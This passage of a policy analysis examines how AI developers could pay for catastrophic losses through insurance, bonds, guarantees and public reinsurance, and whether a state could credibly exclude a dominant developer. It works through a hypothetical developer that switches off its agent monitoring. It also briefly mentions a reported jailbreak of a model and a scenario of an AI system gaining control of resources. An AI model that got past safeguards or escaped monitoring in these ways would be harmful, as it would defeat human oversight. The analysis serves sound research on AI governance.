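Share prices can move sharply even without a disaster. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day near $88.91, a fifth lower. Lenders are warier than shareholders. Bond fund managers expected the main rating agencies to rate the company below investment grade, the lowest grade at which many pension funds and insurers may buy its bonds, according to Hindustan Times. One portfolio manager told The Business Times that Anthropic had "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations".

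Anthropic also has little profit from which to repay a debt gradually. Observer reports that its operating margin in the third quarter was minus 3%. The payers would find few chips to sell, because Anthropic rents large numbers of them from separate companies that borrowed to buy them.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus, in passages discussed by the National Law Review, that insurance might not cover the shortfall. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", which an insurer's lawyers could quote to argue against coverage.

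### OpenAI and developers inside larger groups

There is less public evidence about OpenAI. Its latest valuation was $852 billion as of June (Fortune, 2026), and reports suggested that its finances were weaker than Anthropic's. By October, investors expected a listing to value it above $2 trillion, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026). Neither valuation shows how much cash would be left after a disaster. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings for both companies. A rating would give outsiders an independent view of OpenAI's finances, but agencies mainly assess whether a company will repay its ordinary borrowing. OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks would cover 1% of Developer A's loss.

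Google, Meta and Microsoft develop models inside much larger businesses, whose steady profits from advertising or software might continue after an AI disaster. They are probably better able to repay $30 billion over several years than a company that sells only AI, even though Anthropic had more cash in June than Meta or Microsoft.

They might not have to repay, because a parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. A group that put its AI business into a subsidiary with $9 billion of assets could leave the payers in the same position as those of Developer A, unless the parent had guaranteed the debt or a statute made it liable.

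### Can the largest developers pay for most losses?

These figures support a good case for optimism. A developer with $237 billion of cash could repay Developer A's loss almost eight times over. Most AI accidents will presumably be much smaller, and Bloomberg Law expects most to be severe but not catastrophic. Under the earlier assumptions, if a developer with that much cash switched off its monitoring, full recourse would cost its shareholders an expected $600 million a year, six times what the breach saved.

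In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout treats a lack of assets as only one of several reasons companies take too little care. Another, which he calls charity hazard, is that a company expects a government bailout to limit its losses. A developer that expected the state to forgive its debt would behave much like one that could not pay. Trout's points about competition and overconfident founders also apply to rich companies.

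The richest developers could repay losses of a few billion dollars, and a company with Anthropic's cash could probably repay $30 billion. But public reinsurance exists for the largest losses. It would also cover developers with much less money, and today's rich developers after they have spent what they raised.

### Securing the money in advance

Before any disaster, a scheme could require each developer to secure some of the debt it might later owe. The simplest way is to deposit collateral, such as government bonds, that other creditors cannot claim.

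Moving Developer A's existing money into a deposit would achieve little. Even if the deposit held all of its remaining $9 billion, the payers would recover $9 billion instead of $7.5 billion, and the bondholders would lose the difference. New money from shareholders would help much more. If shareholders had funded a $15 billion deposit before the disaster, the payers would take it and then share the $9 billion with the bondholders, recovering $21.4 billion in total.

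Such a deposit is expensive. If shareholders want a 12% return and the bonds earn 4%, it costs 8% of its value each year. The protection fails if the scheme accepts chips or the developer's own shares, because these could lose most of their value in the disaster. Other lenders may already have taken the best collateral. Anthropic's bank facility, for example, gives its lenders security until two of the three main agencies rate the company investment grade.

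A surety bond would work like the guarantee in the American lorry rules, so the surety would bear the loss if the developer were insolvent. If the surety estimated a 1% chance each year of paying a $5 billion bond and recovering nothing, it would have to charge at least $50 million a year to break even. A nervous surety would demand collateral, which brings back the cost of a deposit, or cancel the bond as the developer's finances weakened. The statute should therefore keep the bond in force for anything the developer did before cancellation.

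A parent company's guarantee requires no money up front, and a parent with billions at stake would have good reason to check the monitoring. Independent developers have no parent, but a business partner can sometimes provide the guarantee instead. Broadcom guaranteed most of a $35 billion financing of chips for Anthropic. The guaranteed debt paid 5.75% interest, while junior debt without the guarantee paid about 8.5%, according to 许. On $5 billion, that gap of about 2.75 percentage points would be about $140 million a year, though part of the gap exists because junior lenders are repaid after the others. Broadcom was helping to sell its own chips, but it would have less reason to guarantee damages for a disaster. The same disaster could also ruin a guarantor that depended on the AI industry.

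If the scheme could claw back $20 million from each of 50 executives, it would recover $1 billion, about 3% of Developer A's loss. Clawback is therefore useful mainly as a deterrent, and executives would probably want higher pay in return for the risk. It fails if they have spent the money or were paid in shares that the disaster made worthless. Holding part of each bonus in cash for five years would solve both problems. The scheme might also reclaim what the responsible executives earned by selling shares before the disaster, since recourse against the company cannot reach that money.

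### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Reti and Weil propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, so the developer's bankruptcy would not affect that money.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the cover each year. Investors in a new and poorly understood risk would want another four to six times that, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each spent $10 million, they could buy between $350 million and $500 million of cover in total, less than 2% of Developer A's loss. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but it would still cover at most a sixth of the loss.

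The event that triggers payment is hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable technical trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not match the harm. A trigger based on losses across the industry avoids disputes over which company was responsible, but weakens each company's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when a technical trigger is met and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

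Reti and Weil also acknowledge that a disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably hurt AI shares, so investors would lose money on the bonds while those shares were falling. Some could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take this as a sign that the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. It might equally mean that investors did not know how to price the risk.

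Catastrophe bonds provide money but don't punish the breach, because investors bear the loss. Reti and Weil would restore some of the incentive by linking each developer's payments to an independent safety index. If switching off the monitoring raised the rate on $5 billion of bonds by two percentage points, the developer would pay $100 million more a year, the same amount Developer A saved.

| Security | Who bears the loss | Yearly cost of $5 billion |
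|---|---|---|
| Deposit funded by shareholders | The developer's shareholders | $400 million |
| Surety bond | The surety, if the developer is insolvent | At least $50 million |
| Guarantee | The guarantor's shareholders | Perhaps $140 million |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | $500 million to $700 million |

### The size of loss at which recourse still works

Recourse penalizes shareholders only up to the amount they would otherwise keep after the disaster, which is $3 billion for Developer A. A company with Anthropic's cash in November 2026 would bear the full cost of a $30 billion debt. A $100 billion debt would take more than two-fifths of that cash while the company still had to pay its suppliers, so full repayment would depend on customers staying. If the loss were several hundred billion dollars, no independent developer could be expected to repay it, and the state would bear most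 of the cost.

A regulator should therefore estimate each year what a developer could pay after a disaster. It could assume that revenue halves and the company cannot sell new shares, then count only the cash that remains after other debts and the next few years' commitments. Developers that fell short would have to provide security.

Developer A's shareholders had $3 billion at stake. They would have complied with slightly more than $5 billion at stake, so they would not have needed enough to repay the whole loss. A deposit of just over $2 billion in new money would have closed the gap for about $160 million a year. Adding the $100 million cost of monitoring gives $260 million, less than the $300 million of expected harm that the monitoring prevents. A $27 billion deposit would put the full $30 billion at stake, but it would cost more than $2 billion a year, which this breach alone could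 not justify.

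## Whether a state could exclude a dominant developer

A developer with too little to lose from repayment might still fear for its business if the state threatened to exclude it from public reinsurance. Exclusion would end cover for the developer's future activities without affecting existing victims' claims. It is the last of the escalating sanctions, and the milder ones depend on it to some extent, because a developer that is sure the state will never exclude it can pay its surcharges and leave the monitoring off.

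### What exclusion does

Where cover is compulsory, excluding a developer amounts to banning it from operating. CSIS gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian crude from the liability cover that protection and indemnity clubs provide. Nearly all major oil ports require a ship to have this cover before it docks. The tankers could not unload, so their owners stopped taking Iranian cargoes, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Other sanctions on Iran's oil and banks also contributed to the fall.

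Japan needed the oil, so its parliament passed a law in June 2012 to get around the restriction. The government guaranteed up to $7.6 billion of liability per tanker, and imports continued. A country that depended on an excluded AI developer could offer it cover in the same way, at least for services within its own borders.

Where cover is voluntary, an excluded developer can keep operating without it, and the people it later harms bear the risk. The private insurer and the industry pool would probably withdraw too, since they sold their layers as part of a tower with the state at the top. If Developer A then caused a $30 billion disaster, its victims would receive $7.5 billion, the same as when no layer pays.

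Customers might enforce an exclusion themselves, but this pressure seems weak in AI. CSIS points out that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they are insured, yet thousands of businesses already buy models from developers whose insurance is tiny compared with what they might owe. For exclusion to protect the public, the scheme has to make cover compulsory, and the state then has to be willing to close a company that many people use.

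### Why a developer might not believe the threat

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the difficulty with an example. A government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect houses there. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is worth the cost. People expect the government to give in, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the policy that was best beforehand stops being best once people have acted on their expectations.

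The threat to exclude a developer is meant to prevent a breach. Once a breach has happened, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would close a company that hospitals and banks may rely on. Exclusion would still help deter other developers, but that benefit would be spread over many years, while the disruption would start immediately.

Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975) describes a person who would rather help someone in need than refuse, whatever the recipient has done. The recipient notices and takes less care of himself. The Samaritan might do better in the long run by sometimes refusing, but finds it too painful when the moment comes. With AI, the people who need help would mostly be the victims and the customers. A careless developer can therefore benefit from the state's sympathy for them, even if nobody sympathizes with the developer.

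The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state enterprises in socialist Hungary seldom closed when they lost money, because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected to be rescued had less reason to control costs and more reason to cultivate officials. An AI developer that expected to be rescued would also have a motive to become hard to replace, because a threat to exclude it would be less believable if more customers depended on it. It could, for instance, sell cheaply to hospitals and government departments and make it difficult for them to leave.

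### The state's choice in numbers

The developer first decides whether to comply with the conditions. If it breaks them and a disaster follows, the state decides whether to enforce its rule. The developer predicts the state's decision before making its own.

Suppose the rule removes all cover from a developer in breach, for both the loss that has happened and any future losses. In invented units of public benefit, enforcing the rule adds 10 by keeping other developers careful. It also subtracts 6 through the disruption of closing the company and 8 by leaving the victims unpaid. Enforcement would make the public 4 units worse off than relenting, so the state relents. A developer that foresees this can break the conditions whenever doing so saves it money.

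If a statute requires the state to pay the victims regardless, the state owes them the same amount whether or not it excludes the developer, so the 8 no longer affects its choice. Exclusion brings a benefit of 10 and a loss of 6, so the state can go through with it.

| Case | Value of upholding the rule | Disruption | Unpaid victims | Net result of enforcing | The state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
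| Breach ends all cover, past and future | 10 | 6 | 8 | −4 | Relents |
| Victims paid regardless | 10 | 6 | 0 | +4 | Excludes |
| Victims paid regardless, dominant developer | 10 | 12 | 0 | −2 | Relents |

Paying victims even when the developer has breached its conditions makes a severe penalty possible, though it may look like a concession to the developer. If penalizing the developer meant leaving victims unpaid, the state probably wouldn't do it.

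This solution stops working once disruption alone costs more than 10, and no compensation rule can change that. In the last row, the developer is so widely used that closing it costs 12, so the state relents even though every victim has been paid.

The 10 is uncertain too. A government that expected many breaches would gain a lot by being firm the first time, because that would establish a reputation for firmness. Frontier AI has only a few developers and will, with luck, have very few disasters, so a government would have little chance to establish one. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may also give little weight to how developers behave in ten years.

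### Flood insurance in excluded communities

The United States has an exclusion rule for the problem in Kydland and Prescott's example. Residents can buy federal flood insurance only if their town or county adopts and enforces building rules for flood-prone land. If a community stops enforcing them, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can put it on probation, which adds a surcharge to each resident's policy, and then suspend it. Residents of a suspended community cannot buy or renew federal policies. The Flood Disaster Protection Act of 1973 also bars federal agencies from paying to repair flood-damaged buildings in the community's mapped flood zones.

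FEMA suspends communities, so a state can sustain an exclusion that hurts people who did not break the rule themselves. But suspending a small town disrupts far less than suspending a large city would, and the exclusion is only partial. Households can still get some help, such as temporary rent, and if the community joins the programme within six months of a declared disaster, its residents can regain access to repair money.

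A harsher part of the 1973 act barred federally regulated banks from lending on property in the flood zones of communities outside the programme, which made it hard to build or sell a house there. Congress lifted the ban in 1977, and lenders now only have to warn borrowers that disaster aid may be unavailable. Congress also retreated on prices. The Biggert-Waters Act of 2012 required many subsidised flood premiums to rise towards the full cost of the risk, but after homeowners protested, Congress repealed or slowed many of the increases in 2014.

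The sanction that survived withholds federal money from one community at a time and lets that community regain eligibility. Excluding a dominant AI developer would be more like the lending ban, which interfered with ordinary business across whole areas and lasted four years.

### Banks that investors expect a state to rescue

Investors in large banks gain or lose money depending on whether governments carry out their threats, so the prices they pay for shares are evidence of what they believe. In 1984, US authorities protected all the depositors of Continental Illinois, a large failing bank, and the chief regulator of national banks then told Congress that the eleven largest were too big to fail. *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) found that those banks' shares gained value from the announcement, while other banks' shares lost value.

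Acharya, Anginer and Warburton's *The End of Market Discipline?* compares the interest that American financial companies paid on their bonds between 1990 and 2012. Riskier companies generally paid more, but risk made much less difference among the largest companies. The study estimates the average saving from expected government support at about 0.3 percentage points a year. On $50 billion of bonds, that would be $150 million a year, more than Developer A saved by switching off its monitoring.

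*Large Bank Holding Companies* (GAO, 2014) found some evidence that reform had made investors less likely to expect the government to rescue large banks. In all 42 of its statistical models, large banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, they paid more to borrow from 2011 to 2013. Most of the models also suggested that large banks would regain their advantage if risk rose to crisis levels again, which is when a threat not to rescue anyone would matter.

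Governments sometimes let a big firm fail, but that does not mean they have stopped rescuing others. The American authorities found no rescue for the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

### OpenAI's request for a backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" for chips and data centres. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that she answered "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop. After an outcry, she wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one.

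David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place" (Newsio, 2025). A day later, officials told Bloomberg that a financial backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

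The dispute concerned loans for construction, not damages after a disaster, and OpenAI was not failing at the time, so the government gave up nothing by making the promise. Sacks's reason is more informative than his promise, because he was claiming, in effect, that losing one developer would cause little disruption. If that is true, the state can exclude a careless developer.

Three of the five companies supply most of the market, so the five are not equal substitutes. If a developer with 40% of the market closed and four others had 15% each, each of the four would have to serve two-thirds more customers. They might be able to lease the closed company's computers, but that would take longer than a weekend.

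A government could also see a particular developer as vital to national security. Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had implied that Washington viewed AI as a strategic asset. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks bailouts "seem like the natural endpoint" if officials regard the race with China as existential. That belief would also make it hard to exclude a leading developer from reinsurance for inadequate monitoring.

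### Eighteen days of export controls

In 2026 the American government restricted a leading developer twice, for reasons unrelated to insurance. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

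The government acted after a partner reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

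On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

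The episode shows that a state can act within hours against one of the world's most valuable private companies. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes it as the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point. It is less clear why the controls ended so soon. The government may have got what it wanted, or it may not have wanted to keep a popular American product offline. Either way, the episode does not show whether the government could tolerate a long ban.

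The disruption was also limited, because Fable had been out for only days and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. The government put similar pressure on OpenAI that month, asking it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI complied before anyone had come to depend on the model, but said this kind of process should not become the norm.

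### The Pentagon's seven months without a clean break

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is a better test of dependence. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The company refused to let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department considered Anthropic a supply chain risk and would phase it out within six months.

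The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military used Claude in the campaign. On 6 March an internal memo allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Mint's *‘Extraordinary circumstances’*. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff delayed replacing Claude, hoping the dispute would end, while others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. One contractor's chief executive said certifying replacement systems could take 12 to 18 months.

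By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that users of Maven, the military's main intelligence platform, much preferred the newer ChatGPT models. But Michael was defending his own department's decision. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", yet people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran.

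On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, over a month after its own deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, who took the delay as proof that such systems are "not just plug and play".

A determined state did exclude a leading developer, but the process took just over seven months, during which it kept relying on a company it had called a security risk. The exclusion was also narrow. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that it covers Defense Department work, not the whole federal government. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions might reduce its 2026 revenue by between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars, but it still raised a record sum from investors in November.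 A developer that lost compulsory cover, by contrast, would lose every customer in the country.

The courts then disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the statute behind it concerns sabotage by an adversary. In September a court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different statute. The majority held that this statute depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling left the restrictions on contractors in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

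The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping restrictions that the company regarded as safeguards. A government that controlled access to compulsory reinsurance might be tempted to use that control in a similar dispute. Anyone designing a scheme therefore has to worry that the state will exclude a developer for the wrong reasons, as well as that it will never dare to exclude one.

### Automatic triggers and independent authorities

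An automatic trigger would exclude a developer that met defined criteria unless the government intervened. This makes relenting harder, because ministers would have to rescue the company publicly instead of quietly doing nothing. Suppose a public rescue would do the government 3 units of harm through embarrassment and lost trust. The government would then let the trigger exclude the dominant developer in the table, because the net harm from exclusion is only 2. If disruption rose from 12 to 14, the net harm would be 4, and the government would override the trigger.

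A trigger therefore lets a state credibly threaten more companies, but not every company. The flood laws also show that a legislature can repeal a rule when it starts to cause hardship.

The state could also hand the decision to an independent authority with its own funding and officials who serve long terms. Buchanan similarly suggested that his Samaritan could appoint an agent and tell him to follow a rule. Many countries leave interest rates to independent central banks partly because elected politicians are tempted to put short-term popularity first. Officials who did not face the next election might value the long-term benefit of upholding the rule at more than 10.

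Officials at an independent body would still feel public pressure. If closing a developer interrupted hospital care, they would take the blame, and a legislature could overrule them within days. Independence probably helps most in intermediate cases, where exclusion is justified but unpopular.

It would also give developers some protection from political disputes. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. According to Anthropic, the June order came in a letter without details of the security concern. An authority for AI reinsurance should have to publish its evidence, rely only on the scheme's conditions and defend its decision in court. Refusing to sell to the military should not be a ground for exclusion.

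### Excluding only new models

If nobody would believe that the state would close a whole company, the state could refuse cover only for the developer's unreleased models. Existing customers would keep the service they rely on, while the developer would lose ground to its rivals every month. The government imposed restrictions roughly like this on two leading developers in June 2026.

A ban on new models has a weakness, because the old models may be the dangerous ones. Developer A's agents were already running without monitoring, and a ban on its next release would leave them running that way unless the regulator also used its power to stop them. A developer might also sell a new model as an update to an old one, so the scheme would have to define a new model by something like the amount of additional training. The ban should still allow security fixes, because blocking them would make the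 existing service less safe.

The export controls also revealed a practical problem, because an order that applied only to foreign nationals led to a shutdown for everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. An exclusion can stay partial only if the developer can stop the prohibited activities without also stopping the permitted ones, and the scheme should test that in advance.

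### Substitute suppliers

The remedies above try to make the state endure the disruption, whereas arranging substitutes in advance reduces it. If this preparation reduced the disruption of closing the dominant developer from 12 to 7, exclusion would bring a net benefit of 3, and the state would not need unusual resolve to go through with it.

Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. The department bought and certified most of its alternatives only after deciding to leave, which is partly why leaving took so long. Hospitals, banks and public agencies could instead keep a second supplier ready and switch to it for a day each year to check that it works. Regulators could approve both systems at the start. The conditions of the reinsurance could also require developers to let customers export their data, instructions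 and records in a form that a rival can use.

If 2,000 critical customers each spent $200,000 a year on a tested alternative, the total would be $400 million. That is more than the $300 million a year of expected harm that Developer A's breach added, so the spending would be hard to justify for this threat alone. But the same preparation would also help in an ordinary outage, a bankruptcy or a price dispute, and the authority could limit it to customers whose failure would endanger lives.

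Substitutes would help less if a disaster exposed a weakness common to every frontier model, because moving customers to another developer would not make them safer. Regulators might then have to restrict all the developers together, which would cause the most disruption.

The notice period also has to give customers enough time to switch. The sanctions above give 35 days before exclusion, while the Pentagon needed seven months. A longer phase-out would be more believable, provided victims stayed covered throughout and the developer ran its monitoring under outside supervision.

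### Developer A before and after the disaster

The threat of exclusion can work even if the state is unlikely to carry it out. Suppose the scheme finds that Developer A, which is worth $100 billion, has its monitoring switched off, and that exclusion would halve the company's value. If its directors think there is only a 5% chance that the state would exclude it, leaving the monitoring off costs shareholders an expected $2.5 billion. Switching it back on costs $100 million a year. Any chance of exclusion above 0.2% would justify the first year's monitoring.

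Exclusion is such a strong deterrent here because it happens while the owners still have a great deal to lose, whereas recourse after the disaster can take only the $3 billion they have left. A smaller penalty can deter as much if the developer thinks it more likely to be imposed. If a delay to new models would cost Developer A $5 billion, and its directors thought the delay 50% likely, the expected cost would also be $2.5 billion.

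These figures are based on the assumption that directors take a small chance of ruin seriously. A company convinced that the country cannot manage without it may put that chance at zero, and it might be right if the state has publicly backed down once.

Exclusion is a much weaker penalty after the disaster, because under full recourse Developer A's shareholders would have nothing left to lose. It could also cost the state money. If part of the company's remaining $9 billion is the value of a business that is still running, and closing it cut the total to $5 billion, the insurer, the pool and the state would together recover about $4.2 billion instead of $7.5 billion. The state would bear half of that loss, about $1.7 billion, through its own claim for repayment, so it would have another reason to keep the company open. It could avoid some of the loss by first moving the essential services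 to a bridge company or a safer rival, then excluding only what remained.
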